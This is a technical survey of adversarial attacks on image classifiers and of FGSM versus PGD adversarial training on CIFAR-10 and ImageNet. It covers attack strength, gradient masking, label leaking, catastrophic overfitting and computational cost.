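Using 2,000 times as much computation lowered the measured accuracy by 6.3 points and more than doubled the error rate, from 4.4% to 10.7%. The margin loss was less effective than cross-entropy on this network. Accuracy was 94.0% after 40 steps with the margin loss and 93.2% after 40 steps with cross-entropy.

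Whether cross-entropy or the margin loss gives the stronger attack can depend on the network. Pan, Li and Yao (2024), in *Adversarial Initialization with Universal Adversarial Perturbation*, tested a PGD-trained ResNet-18, a medium-sized image network, on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. It kept 52.6% accuracy under 50-step PGD and 51.1% under the attack they list as C&W. Differences of about a point in either direction don't show that either loss is stronger in general.

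The ranking changes again when the attacker has no access to the model and has to prepare the pictures on a different one. Kurakin and colleagues took pictures that fooled one ImageNet network and tested them on another. The second network misclassified 47% to 59% of the FGSM pictures, 30% to 46% of the BIM pictures, and only 9% to 15% of the least-likely-class pictures. They suggest that iterative attacks transfer less well because they fit their changes to the particular weights of the network they run on. Part of FGSM's lead comes from counting only successful pictures. When they tested every altered picture, whether or not it had fooled the first network, the second network's error rates were much closer, at 45% to 55% for FGSM and 40% to 51% for BIM.

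How well an attack transfers to other models matters little when choosing one for adversarial training, because adversarial training runs the attack on the same model it trains.

### The smallest change that succeeds

Carlini and Wagner compared how much different attacks had to change an image to make an undefended CIFAR-10 network predict a randomly chosen target class. Under the L-infinity norm, they measured the largest change to any pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, and averaged it over successful attacks. Their own attack needed a change of 0.013 (about 3.3 out of 255), and BIM, also called iterative FGSM, needed 0.014 (about 3.6 out of 255). Both reached the target class every time. FGSM reached it in only 51% of attempts and needed a change of 0.029 (about 7.4 out of 255) when it succeeded.

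That comparison set no limit on computation. *AttackBench* (2025) capped every attack at 2,000 passes per picture, counting forward and backward passes separately. It covers 102 implementations of 20 attacks, and on CIFAR-10 it ran them against five networks, four of which had some defence. For fixed-budget attacks, it added a search for the smallest perturbation budget at which the attack works, so that they could also be compared by distance.

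Its score, called optimality, rests on a curve of robust accuracy against budget. A stronger attack pushes the curve down sooner and leaves less area under it. Write ρ for clean accuracy, A(a) for the area under the curve of attack a, and A* for the area under the curve of an imaginary best attack, which uses the smallest change that any tested attack found for each picture. If ε₀ is the budget at which the best attack has fooled the model on every picture, then

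$$\text{optimality}(a)=\frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0-A(a)}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0-A^{*}}$$

Suppose the best known distances for five correctly classified pictures are 2, 5, 7, 9 and 12. Then ε₀ is 12, and A* is the average distance, 7. Suppose an attack finds errors at distances 3, 6, 9 and 12 on the first four pictures and fails on the fifth. The failure counts as 12, so the attack's area is 8.4 and its optimality is (12 − 8.4)/(12 − 7), or 72%. The benchmark averages this score over its networks. These are its L-infinity results on CIFAR-10.

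| Attack | Success at any size of change | Optimality | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | 99.9% | 94.6% | 999 | 989 |
| PGD | 100% | 93.2% | 1,000 | 990 |
| FGSM | 97.6% | 62.9% | 40 | 20 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 86.2% | 62.5% | 1,321 | 640 |

FGSM fools the networks on nearly every picture if it may make the change large enough, so its success rate is high even though its optimality is low. It also uses very few passes through the network. The Carlini-Wagner attack scores no better than FGSM on optimality, although it is designed to find small changes. This is at least partly because *AttackBench* limited the whole search to 2,000 passes, while most implementations run 10,000 iterations for each of several values of c. On 14% of pictures, the shortened attack found no change of any size that fooled the network.

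The table is slightly unfair to the two low scorers, because the benchmark reports the best of several similar implementations for high-ranking attacks and the worst for low-ranking ones. It also covers the L-infinity version of the Carlini-Wagner attack, whereas most people use the L2 version, which is in neither the top five nor the bottom five L2 entries on CIFAR-10.

The same attack can vary in strength between implementations. On ImageNet under the L-infinity norm, APGD, an automatic version of PGD, scored 97% in one library and 39.1% in its original code. *AttackBench* notes that the two implementations use different loss functions by default.

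The Carlini-Wagner attack makes the smallest changes when computation is unlimited, and BIM performs best when computation is tightly limited. FGSM succeeded less often than BIM and made larger changes in both comparisons, but it needs less computation.

### Why tests use stronger attacks than training does

A model can learn to resist the attack it trains on without becoming robust to others, and testing it with the same attack would miss that failure. A stronger attack at test time also brings the measured accuracy closer to the true worst-case accuracy. The measured accuracy can't fall below that worst case as long as the attack stays within the perturbation budget.

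A training attack runs on every picture in every pass through the data, while a test attack runs once on a smaller set, so even a very thorough test can take less computation than the training. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures and 10,000 test pictures. Over 100 passes through the training set, a seven-step attack takes 35 million gradient evaluations. A 1,000-step attack on the test set takes 10 million, less than a third as many.

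For some years researchers tested mainly with PGD and chose the number of steps, step size and loss themselves. A poor choice made a defence look stronger than it was. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack in 2020 so that researchers would not have to choose these settings. It combines four attacks and counts an image as correctly classified only if none of them causes an error. Two are versions of APGD, one using cross-entropy and the other a rescaled margin loss. APGD adjusts its step size according to whether the loss is still rising. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that causes an error. The fourth, Square Attack, changes square patches at random and keeps the changes that help, so it needs no gradients.

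The rescaled loss addresses a failure of cross-entropy, whose gradient can round to zero when the gaps between logits are large. For example, suppose an image has logits of 5 for the true class, 3 for the runner-up and 1 for a third class. Multiplying all of the network's logits by 100 leaves every prediction the same, but the gap between the top two grows from 2 to 200. The runner-up's probability is then about 10⁻⁸⁷, which rounds to zero in the usual single precision. The cross-entropy gradient also becomes zero, so PGD has no direction to follow. The rescaled loss divides the gap between the top two logits by the gap between the first and third, which gives 2/4 = 0.5 before the multiplication and 200/400 = 0.5 after it.

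Pan and colleagues measured the accuracy of their PGD-trained ResNet-18 as 53.8% under 10-step PGD, 52.6% under 50-step PGD and 48.7% under AutoAttack. The 40 extra PGD steps lowered accuracy by 1.2 points, and AutoAttack, which uses a more varied set of attacks, lowered it by another 3.9. Once accuracy under PGD has levelled off, running more steps gives little information about errors that a different loss or search would find.

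The choice of test can change which training method looks better. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) retrained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with more than twenty training methods under common settings. The one-step method SSAT kept 51.5% accuracy under 50-step PGD, ahead of standard PGD training at 46.3%. Under AutoAttack, SSAT fell to 38.3%, while PGD training fell only to 44.3%. The earlier paper by Pan and colleagues, which shares two authors with this one, lists the same method as FGSM-CKPT and reports a similar drop in a separate set of runs, from 50.6% to 38.6%.

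Robust accuracy measured with AutoAttack is still only an upper bound on a model's robustness. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* describes an attack that chooses starting points based on patterns in its earlier successes and stops working on images that seem hard to attack. The paper reports lower robust accuracy than existing methods found on all of the nearly 50 defended models tested, with about a tenth as many iterations on average.

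### Counting gradient evaluations

FGSM training takes 2 gradient evaluations per image for each weight update, one for the attack and one for the update itself. Training on BIM or PGD with K steps takes K + 1. Training on Carlini-Wagner takes N × M + 1, where N is the number of values of c the attack tries and M is the number of iterations for each value.

Carlini and Wagner compare loss functions using 20 values of c with 10,000 iterations each, which takes 200,001 gradient evaluations when the weight update is included. The cap in *AttackBench* needs less computation. It allows 2,000 passes, which amount to 1,000 gradient evaluations, or 1,001 with the weight update.

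The totals below are calculated for a CIFAR-10 training run of 100 passes through 50,000 images, or 5 million images counting repeats.

| Attack used in training | Evaluations per picture and update | Evaluations in the full run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 5 million |
| FGSM | 2 | 10 million |
| BIM or PGD, 7 steps | 8 | 40 million |
| BIM or PGD, 10 steps | 11 | 55 million |
| Carlini-Wagner, capped | 1,001 | 5 billion |
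| Carlini-Wagner, 20 × 10,000 | 200,001 | 1 trillion |

At the paper's settings, Carlini-Wagner training would take about 25,000 times as many evaluations as seven-step PGD training, and the capped version would take 125 times as many. Stopping each search early would save some evaluations, but a Carlini-Wagner search continues after finding an error in order to find a smaller change.

The extra evaluations add time but hardly any memory, because a program can discard the intermediate results of one attack step before it starts the next. Pan and Yao measured peak memory use of 1.39 GB for FGSM training and 1.30 GB for PGD training.

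### Counts against measured times

In the same benchmark, 100 training passes through CIFAR-10 took about 33 minutes with FGSM (1,996 seconds) and just under two hours with PGD (6,954 seconds), about 3.5 times as long.

Comparing this with the count requires the number of PGD steps, which neither Pan and Yao nor the *FastAT Benchmark* project page gives. With seven steps, as Mądry and colleagues chose, the count predicts a ratio of 8 to 2, or 4. With ten steps, it predicts 5.5. A ratio of 3.5, taken literally, would mean six steps.

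The measured ratio could be smaller than the count for two reasons. Both training runs also load and augment pictures, update the weights and check progress on held-out data, which takes the same time whatever the attack. PGD may also have used seven steps instead of ten. With ten steps, the measured times fit 551 seconds for each evaluation in the count and 894 seconds of shared work. With seven, they fit 826 seconds for each evaluation and 343 seconds of shared work.

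The other possibility is that the attack's evaluations take less time than the one that updates the weights. In each layer, a backward pass computes the gradient for that layer's weights and passes the gradient back towards the input. The attack needs only the gradient at the input, so the code can skip the weight gradients. If it does, and if a forward pass and each of the two backward computations take about equally long, an attack step takes two-thirds as long as a full evaluation. The predicted ratio is then 3.4 for seven steps and 4.6 for ten.

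The other datasets weakly suggest that a fixed overhead per picture doesn't account for most of the gap. The ratio was 3.2 on CIFAR-100, which has pictures of the same size, and 3.5 on Tiny-ImageNet, whose pictures have four times as many pixels. Each evaluation takes longer on larger pictures, so the ratio should have risen noticeably if fixed overhead explained most of the gap, but it hardly rose. However, loading and augmenting also take longer for larger pictures, so we can't determine the number of steps from these times.

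Small differences in these times mean little. FGSM training with a random start does slightly more work than plain FGSM training, yet it finished in 1,902 seconds, 5% sooner. The choice of software can change the times far more. In *AttackBench*, BIM from one library took 692 seconds and PGD from another took 282, with almost the same number of passes. Pan and colleagues reported that their one-step method trained about 3.6 times as fast as PGD, while the later benchmark's times for the same method give a ratio of 2.7. Counts of gradient evaluations carry over between machines better than seconds do, though they overstate how much time extra attack steps add.

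No such correction changes the conclusion for Carlini-Wagner training. If one evaluation per picture takes 551 to 998 seconds over the whole run (the upper figure assumes no shared work), training with the paper's settings would take between three and a half and a little over six years on the benchmark's hardware. The capped version would take roughly six to twelve days, compared with two hours for PGD.

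## What goes wrong when a model trains on FGSM examples

FGSM training can lower the loss at the one point that a full-size step reaches and leave it high elsewhere in the box. A loss that depends on one number shows how this happens. Let d be the change to the input, with a budget of 1, and let the loss be

$$L(d)=3+d-1.2d^2$$

At the clean input, where d = 0, the loss is 3 and its slope is 1. FGSM overshoots the peak and ends at d = 1, where the loss is 2.8, so the attacked input is easier for the model than the clean one. BIM with steps of 0.25 ends up alternating between 0.25 and 0.5, where the loss is about 3.2. The maximum loss is 3.21, near d = 0.42.

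Training on the FGSM example should ideally lower the loss for every d between −1 and 1. But the update uses only the loss at d = 1, and bending the loss curve more sharply also lowers that loss. If training changed the loss to 3 + 2d − 4d², the training loss at d = 1 would fall from 2.8 to 1, but the maximum loss, now at d = 0.25, would rise from 3.21 to 3.25, making the model slightly less robust.

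### Label leaking, gradient masking and catastrophic overfitting

FGSM uses the true label to compute its change to a picture, so the change carries information about the label. A model can learn to use this information as a shortcut, an effect called label leaking. Kurakin and colleagues, who discovered the effect, count a label as leaked if the model classifies a picture correctly after an attack that used the true label, but wrongly after a corresponding attack that did not. The usual sign is higher accuracy on attacked pictures than on clean ones.

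In gradient masking, the gradient near an input stops pointing to changes that would fool the model, although such changes still exist. *Bilateral Adversarial Training* (2018) attributes masking to a very jagged loss surface and considers it more general and more severe than label leaking. A network trained on one-step examples shows masking if a one-step attack does more damage when it avoids the gradient at the clean image, for instance by starting from a random nearby point or using another network's gradient.

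*SORA* (2026) describes catastrophic overfitting as a sudden fall to 0% in robustness to multi-step attacks within a few epochs (passes through the training data), while robustness to FGSM rises rapidly. Researchers have to test with a multi-step attack throughout training to detect it, because accuracy on FGSM examples does not reflect the fall.

The same network can have all of these problems. Gradient masking can also occur without label leaking, because the loss surface can become distorted even when the attack doesn't use the true label.

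Athalye and colleagues proposed a set of checks for gradient masking in 2018, and *Modeling Adversarial Noise for Adversarial Training* (2021) applies five of them to its own defence. Without masking, one-step attacks should not beat iterative ones, and attacks prepared on another network should not beat attacks that use the model's own gradients. An attack with no limit on the size of the change should always succeed, random sampling should not find errors that PGD missed, and raising the limit should produce more errors. The defence passed these checks. For example, its accuracy was 76.8% after one PGD step and 44.8% after 40, and it fell to 8.1% when the limit rose from 8 to 64.

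These checks mainly catch masking that hides errors from iterative attacks. A network that has collapsed under FGSM training easily passes the check that compares one-step and iterative attacks, because PGD is far stronger against it than FGSM is.

### One-step training on ImageNet

Kurakin and colleagues ran the first large test of one-step adversarial training. They trained their main ImageNet network on the one-step least-likely-class attack because it gave better results than plain FGSM. The table compares that network's top-1 accuracy with that of a normally trained one.

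| Budget | One step, adversarially trained | BIM, adversarially trained | BIM, ordinary training | Least-likely, iterative, adversarially trained | Least-likely, iterative, ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 73.5% | 30.0% | 31.4% | 29.1% | 23.3% |
| 4 | 74.0% | 25.2% | 28.1% | 7.5% | 5.5% |
| 8 | 74.5% | 23.5% | 26.4% | 3.0% | 1.8% |
| 16 | 73.9% | 23.2% | 25.9% | 1.5% | 0.7% |

At a budget of 16, the network lost less than four points from its clean accuracy of 77.6% against the attack it trained on. Against BIM, its accuracy was 23.2%, slightly worse than the 25.9% of a network with no adversarial training. The test set has 50,000 pictures, so sampling error on each figure is only about 0.2 points, but a second training run might have narrowed or reversed the gap. Against the iterative least-likely-class attack, the trained network did a little better than the untrained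 one, by 5.8 points at a budget of 2 and by less than one point at 16.

When Kurakin and colleagues doubled the number of filters in each layer, accuracy under one-step attacks came close to clean accuracy, but none of their networks achieved this under iterative attacks. Training on iterative examples had not helped either, so they suspected that much larger models were needed.

### Reading the label from the change

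When Kurakin and colleagues trained and tested a network with plain FGSM, it classified 76.6% of clean images correctly, but 87.0% of images attacked at a budget of 16 and 88.7% at a budget of 8. A working attack cannot make a classifier more accurate overall, so FGSM was not working as an attack on this network.

Their explanation is that a one-step method that uses the true label makes a simple, predictable change, which the network learns to recognise. Two observations support this. When they trained and tested with the least-likely-class attack, which does not use the true label, accuracy on attacked pictures stayed below clean accuracy. The effect also disappeared with iterative attacks, presumably because several steps produce more varied changes. They therefore advise against measuring robustness with FGSM or any other one-step attack that uses the true label.

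In an appendix to the same paper, Kurakin and colleagues trained networks on several one-step attacks and tested each with ordinary FGSM at a budget of 16. The network trained on FGSM kept 83.2% accuracy. A network trained on a version of FGSM that uses the predicted label instead of the true one kept only 40.0%, barely above the 36.7% of a network without adversarial training. The two training attacks make identical changes whenever the model's prediction is right, so the gap must come from pictures that the model got wrong at some point in training. For those pictures, the true label provides information that the model's prediction does not.

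But leaked labels explain only part of the resistance to FGSM. Training on the least-likely-class attack, which does not use true labels, still gave 72.2% on the same test.

Label leaking went unnoticed in earlier work because the effect was small. Kurakin and colleagues re-examined the MNIST classifier that Goodfellow and colleagues had trained on FGSM examples, and found at most 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test digits. For most perturbation budgets, the attack caused more errors than leaks, so accuracy was still lower on attacked digits than on clean ones.

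Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay (2017), in *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding*, object that a network can classify FGSM images more accurately than clean ones even when the attack used in training ignores the true labels. They trained a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10 with one such attack, the one-step least-likely-class method. The network classified 95.2% of FGSM images correctly at a budget of 16, compared with 92.3% of clean images. Under BIM with a budget of only 4, its accuracy was 9.2%.

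Na and colleagues explain this by the shape of the loss. For 128 test pictures, they measured the correlation between the loss gradients at the clean picture and at the FGSM picture. In a smaller network trained the same way, the correlation became slightly negative at budgets between 1 and 3. Moving further along the original gradient then lowers the loss, as in the one-number example, where the slope is 1 at d = 0 and −1.4 at d = 1. An attack that overshoots this way can turn a wrong prediction into a right one. Na and colleagues also found that the gradients at FGSM and least-likely-class pictures resemble each other, which would explain why training on one attack distorts the loss along the direction of the other.

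Their experiment shows that a network can score higher on FGSM pictures than on clean ones without training on perturbations computed from the true label. The label may still matter, because FGSM used it at test time, and the same network scored 90.7%, below its clean accuracy, on least-likely-class pictures at a budget of 16. In the ImageNet experiments, too, accuracy rose far above clean accuracy only after training on FGSM itself. The results are easiest to explain if one-step training generally makes the attack overshoot, and using true labels in the training attack also adds a pattern from which the network can infer the label.

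### Training that weakens its own attack

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, describe the underlying problem with the training objective. One-step training replaces the inner maximum with the loss at the point the attack returns. A sufficiently flexible network can make that loss small by becoming robust, so that no permitted change produces a high loss. It can also reach a degenerate solution, in which

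$$L(x_{\text{FGSM}},y)\;\ll\;\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(x',y)$$

A model trained on FGSM examples can reach a low training loss either by becoming robust or by learning weights that make FGSM a weak attack. In the second, degenerate solution, the loss at the FGSM point is far below the worst loss in the box of allowed perturbations. This solution exists because the weights determine the gradient that FGSM follows as well as the classification, so each update also changes the next attack. Both solutions give a low training loss, so a low training loss doesn't show which one the model has learned.

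To see which solution training had reached, Tramèr and colleagues examined the ImageNet network that Kurakin and colleagues had trained. On 1,000 random test images, they compared the loss after one step with the highest loss that an iterative attack could find. The resulting approximation ratio was 19% for an ordinary network and 7% for the adversarially trained one. They also measured the average cosine similarity between the one-step and multi-step changes, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. It was 0.13 for the ordinary network and 0.02 for the adversarially trained one.

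The average gradient length rose from 0.10 to 0.17. The loss had become steeper right next to each picture and then curved downward more sharply, like the change from 3 + d − 1.2d² to 3 + 2d − 4d², where d is the distance from the picture. A flat loss around each picture could also make a one-step attack weak, but its gradients would be small.

If the distortion is close to the clean image, an attacker can avoid it by starting with a small random step, as R+FGSM does. Tramèr and colleagues tested this with a budget of 16/256, split equally between the random step and a gradient step. They compared it with an attack that took two gradient steps of the same size. The table gives top-1 error rates.

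| Attack | Ordinary Inception v3 | One-step-trained Inception v3 | One-step-trained Inception ResNet v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One full step | 69.6% | 26.6% | 21.4% |
| Random half-step, then gradient half-step | 80.0% | 64.8% | 37.5% |
| Two gradient half-steps | 86.3% | 58.3% | 41.6% |

On the Inception v3 trained on one-step examples, the random half-step raised the error rate from 26.6% to 64.8% with no extra gradient evaluations. This was a higher error rate than two gradient steps produced, so a random direction was a better start than the gradient at the clean image. On the other trained network, two gradient steps were stronger than a random start, but the random start still exposed errors that plain one-step testing had missed.

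Attacks computed on other networks also indicate that training weakened the attacks generated from the trained network's own gradient. One-step changes computed on an undefended Inception v4 produced a 36.3% error rate on the trained Inception v3, compared with 26.6% for changes computed from its own gradient. The trained network's changes were also weaker against an ordinary Inception v3, producing a 36.4% error rate, compared with 43.8% for changes from Inception v4. If the trained network had only learned to recognise FGSM's usual pattern, its gradients should still have produced changes that harmed an undefended network about as much as Inception v4's did.

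Tramèr and colleagues then generated some of the training examples using fixed networks, whose gradients the training could not alter. The approximation ratio for Inception v3 rose from 7% to between 13% and 18%. This supports their explanation, although the resulting networks remained about as vulnerable to iterative attacks on their own gradients. Adding the random step to the training attack did not prevent the problem in their MNIST experiment, where the network scored above 90% on the attack it trained with but 18.0% under 20-step PGD.

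Mądry and colleagues found an even wider gap on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8. The table compares their FGSM-trained network with the ordinary and PGD-trained ones described earlier. It also gives each network's loss on the kind of examples it trained on.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under PGD | Loss on its training examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% | 0.0037 |
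| FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0056 |
| PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% | 0.0218 |

The FGSM-trained network was more accurate on FGSM examples than on clean images, but it misclassified every image under PGD. Its loss on FGSM examples was close to the loss that ordinary training reached on clean images, so training had almost fully solved the one-step objective without producing any robustness to PGD. A smaller network showed the same pattern, with 90.9% accuracy under FGSM and 0.0% under PGD.

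Mądry and colleagues call this label leaking and attribute it to the very restricted set of examples that FGSM produces. The figures fit the degenerate solution that Tramèr and colleagues describe equally well. Telling the two explanations apart would require testing the network with a one-step attack that does not use the true label, and with one that starts from a random point.

### The collapse during training

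*Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) compared the losses under FGSM and PGD attacks during training, which shows when FGSM training fails. Early in FGSM training, the two attacks raised the loss by about the same amount. Later, a large gap opened as the network began to mask its gradients. Under PGD training, the gap was small at both the start and the end.

In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM and a budget of 8/255. Catastrophic overfitting occurred between epochs 19 and 21 in all three runs. In one run, accuracy under ten-step PGD on held-out images fell from 45% to 0.5% in a single epoch, while the network continued to resist FGSM.

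Checkpoints were saved every 100 batches. Between the last healthy checkpoint and the first collapsed one, accuracy under PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine similarity between the directions of the training attack and the PGD attack fell from 0.82 to 0.00. The FGSM step had stopped being a useful attack, so the network was in effect training on clean images, which would explain the rise in clean accuracy.

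Measured at even more frequent checkpoints, the main fall in robustness took about 75 batches. The similarity between the two attack directions had already been declining for 200 to 300 batches, from 0.79 to 0.32. Measurements taken once per epoch gave no reliable warning. Some multi-step tests also missed the damage: accuracy under PGD with three steps of 2/255 rose to 86% while the network was failing against ten-step PGD.

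The pictures became vulnerable at different times. Of the pictures in a held-out set of 1,000 that had been robust, 16% failed at least 100 batches before the median one. The early failures tended to be pictures for which the network scored the true class only slightly above the next most likely class. Pictures failed in a similar order on a second, independently trained network.

For about nineteen epochs at 8/255, training with one linear step produced a network that resisted ten-step PGD about 45% of the time. The step then became useless because the network had changed during training. The second premise of the usual case for iterative attacks, that one linear step is too crude at the usual budgets, therefore needs revising.

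### Why training does not undo the damage

Pan's explanation concerns the path of the weights. Alongside the current weights w, the program kept a running average w̄ that gives recent values more influence. This average still had 44% to 46% accuracy under PGD while the current weights collapsed. Pan then measured networks on the straight line between the two:

$$w(\alpha)=\bar w+\alpha\,(w-\bar w)$$

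At α = 0 the network has the averaged weights, and at α = 1 it has the current ones. Pan computed new FGSM examples at each point and measured the training loss on them. For twelve pairs of weights, some from before the collapse and some from after, the loss changed by no more than 7.5% along the line. For the pairs from after the collapse, moving from the average to the current weights removed 69% to 77% of the robustness to PGD. Most of that drop came beyond an α of about 0.6 to 0.8.

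Pan describes the collapse as a drift of the weights along a direction v in which the training loss hardly changes. The gradient of the loss has almost no component along v, so the expected training step in that direction is close to zero. Once the weights have moved along v, training does almost nothing to move them back.

The flat loss explains why training doesn't return the weights to a robust solution, but it explains less well why they leave one. Random drift could go in any of the many directions in which the loss is flat, and most of them need not harm robustness. Yet three runs collapsed within about two epochs of one another, which suggests that the drift is systematic. Pan concedes that the drift in plain FGSM training has a persistent bias, strong enough to eventually pull the weight average with it.

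The robustness of the average during the collapse is also weaker evidence than it may seem. With the decay rate Pan used, the average mostly covers the last 2,000 or so batches, so during a 75-batch collapse it would consist mostly of older, robust weights, whatever the cause. Its behavior over many epochs is more informative. In 11 earlier benchmark runs on CIFAR-10 in which the weights collapsed, the average collapsed 6 to 24 epochs later in four runs and did not collapse within the 100 epochs of training in the other seven.

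The 7.5% change in Pan's total loss could be a much larger share of the part that training can still reduce. The network was trained with label smoothing of 0.4, which teaches it to give some probability to the wrong classes. If Pan's loss includes this smoothing, it cannot fall below about 1.4, however good the network is.

Pan reports that the collapsed weights had no lower training loss than the averaged ones, whereas Tramèr and colleagues describe a degenerate solution that training tends toward because its loss is low. These accounts may describe different stages of training. Pan measured the loss around the collapse, while Mądry and colleagues recorded near-zero loss in a finished network. Moving into the collapsed region may not lower the loss immediately, but further training there lowers it easily because the examples are no longer difficult.

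### Rival explanations of the collapse

*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) traces the collapse to abnormal adversarial examples, training pictures whose loss falls under an attack meant to raise it. The change to d = 1 in the opening example is one case. A few appear before the collapse, when the network is only slightly distorted. According to the paper, training on them distorts the network further and produces more of them.

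If this explanation is right, abnormal examples should become more common before the collapse, and suppressing them should prevent it. The 2025 work reports that abnormal examples did increase early and that adding a penalty to suppress them prevented the collapse. The penalty does not seem to work in every setting. In the benchmark results that Pan reproduces, a method with this penalty averaged 8.7% accuracy under AutoAttack on Tiny-ImageNet, with a standard deviation of 11.7 points between runs, so at least some runs probably failed. Abnormal examples may also be an early symptom of the bending loss rather than its cause.

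Another explanation is that the network overfits to one step size. Plain FGSM moves nearly every pixel by exactly ε, so the network trains only on changes of that size and can learn to resist them while remaining vulnerable to smaller ones. If so, a shorter step in the FGSM direction should fool a collapsed network where the full step fails, and varying the step size during training should help. *SORA* lists several methods that adapt the step size for this purpose.

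Step size cannot be the whole cause of gradient masking. Kurakin and colleagues drew a new ε for each image, and their network still had the distorted gradients that Tramèr and colleagues measured. Pan's three-step test is also hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the step-size explanation. The collapsed network resisted the test's steps of 2/255, which were much shorter than the training step of 8/255.

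*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes a network respond to a particular pattern in the input, called a trigger. FGSM takes a single step, which restricts the directions in which it can change a picture. The network can then learn to treat those changes as a trigger for the right answer. This explanation is similar to label leaking.

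If the trigger carries information about the class, FGSM changes should have features in common within each class. Adding the FGSM change from one picture to a picture of another class should also pull the prediction towards the first picture's class. PGD changes should not do this, since the network did not train on them. The paper measures how similar the changes are, but similarity alone does not identify a trigger. The paper suggests that PGD changes can be more alike within a class because several steps find more meaningful directions.

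These explanations are partly compatible. A network could learn a trigger because every change has the same size, abnormal examples could be the first pictures on which the trigger works, and a flat training loss could keep the weights from returning. But the explanations imply different remedies for the collapse. Penalizing abnormal examples should be enough if they cause it, and varying the step size should be enough if a single step size is the cause. More varied directions should help if the trigger explanation is right, and moving the weights back should help if Pan's is. Success with one remedy is only weak evidence for its explanation, because almost any of these changes also makes the FGSM examples less predictable.

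### Where the budget is small

The case against FGSM training weakens as the budget shrinks. For a small change δ to the input, the loss is approximately

$$L(x+\delta)\approx L(x)+g^{\top}\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\delta$$

where g is the gradient and the matrix H describes how the gradient changes from place to place. FGSM takes account of g and ignores H. Halving the budget halves the largest possible contribution of the gradient term but divides that of the curvature term by four, so the linear approximation becomes relatively more accurate.

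With the loss 3 + d − 1.2d², FGSM finds the exact maximum for any budget up to about 0.42. For budgets between 0.42 and 0.83, it goes past the peak but still raises the loss above its clean value. The attack makes the input easier to classify only when the budget exceeds 0.83.

Mądry and colleagues observe that at smaller budgets the loss is often linear enough for FGSM to find examples close to those PGD finds, which makes FGSM a reasonable attack to train against. They do not say how small the budget has to be. The threshold probably depends on the network and the data, and it can change during training as the loss becomes less linear.

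Kurakin and colleagues trained their ImageNet network with budgets of up to 16. When they tested it at a budget of only 2, its accuracy was 73.5% under the one-step attack but 30.0% under BIM, so training with larger steps had left it vulnerable even to very small changes.

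## How many iterations a training attack needs

The third premise of the usual case for iterative attacks is that a few small steps find a perturbation close to the worst one within the budget. Seven or ten gradient evaluations per image would then give training nearly all the benefit an attack can provide. Otherwise, PGD training could have a milder form of FGSM training's weakness, with low loss at the points the attack reaches and higher loss elsewhere in the box.

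### The loss plateau

Mądry and colleagues recorded the cross-entropy loss while running PGD 20 times on the same image, each time from a different random point in the box of allowed perturbations. The loss rose steadily, then levelled off after a small number of steps, and the runs ended at similar values, especially on CIFAR-10. Ordinary and PGD-trained networks both showed this plateau, but it was much lower on the PGD-trained ones.

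Their test with 100,000 random starts per picture, described earlier, agrees with this result. Some of the changes PGD found pointed partly against the gradient at the clean picture, so a single step from that picture could not have found them.

Mądry and colleagues conjecture that no gradient attack will do much better than PGD. They compare this to cryptography, where a system counts as secure if no attacker with realistic computing power can break it. Nearly all optimisation in machine learning uses gradients, so a network that resists PGD should resist the attacks people can run in practice.

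In the experiments, repeating PGD or running it for longer added little to the loss it reached. These results do not establish how close that loss is to the true maximum, because every run used the same method and the test with 100,000 starts covered only ten images.

Later work reached a loss above the plateau. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) attacked the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks of Mądry and colleagues with APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. The baseline was PGD with momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, run for 1,000 steps at seven step sizes between 2ε and ε/100. APGD reached a higher average loss at every number of steps tested, from 25 to 1,000, and almost always lowered accuracy further. Since APGD also uses only gradients, plain PGD is not the strongest attack of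 that kind. The conjecture can still hold if the extra loss is small.

A small increase in loss can matter for accuracy. If a network gives nearly all its probability to two classes, it makes a mistake once the loss passes 0.693, where the two classes tie. Restarts on one picture might all end at losses between 0.66 and 0.70, yet some would fool the network and others would not. An attacker needs only one success. If each restart has a 0.1% chance of fooling the network, 1,000 independent restarts have a 63% chance of at least one success.

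*Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) reports a robust accuracy of 57.4% for an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. An attack with 100 steps and no restarts lowered this only to 57.2%, while 100 steps with 1,000 restarts lowered it to 52.9%. The last figure is based on 1,000 test images and has a sampling error of about 1.6 points, so the true effect of the restarts could be noticeably smaller or larger than the roughly four points measured.

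These missed errors matter less for training than for testing. Training needs a change with nearly the highest loss, and the plateau suggests that one short run usually finds one. Testing checks whether any permitted change fools the network, so a difference of a few hundredths in the loss can change the result.

### Seven steps on CIFAR-10

Mądry and colleagues used seven-step PGD to train a residual network with layers ten times wider than usual on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy was 50.0% against seven-step PGD and 45.8% against 20-step PGD.

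The difference of 4.2 points shows that accuracy had not quite levelled off at seven steps. The network classified some test images correctly under the training attack but not under a longer run of the same attack. Accuracy seems to level off soon afterwards. In *Bilateral Adversarial Training*, a network trained with the same recipe kept 51.2% accuracy under seven steps, 47.6% under 20 and 47.2% under 100.

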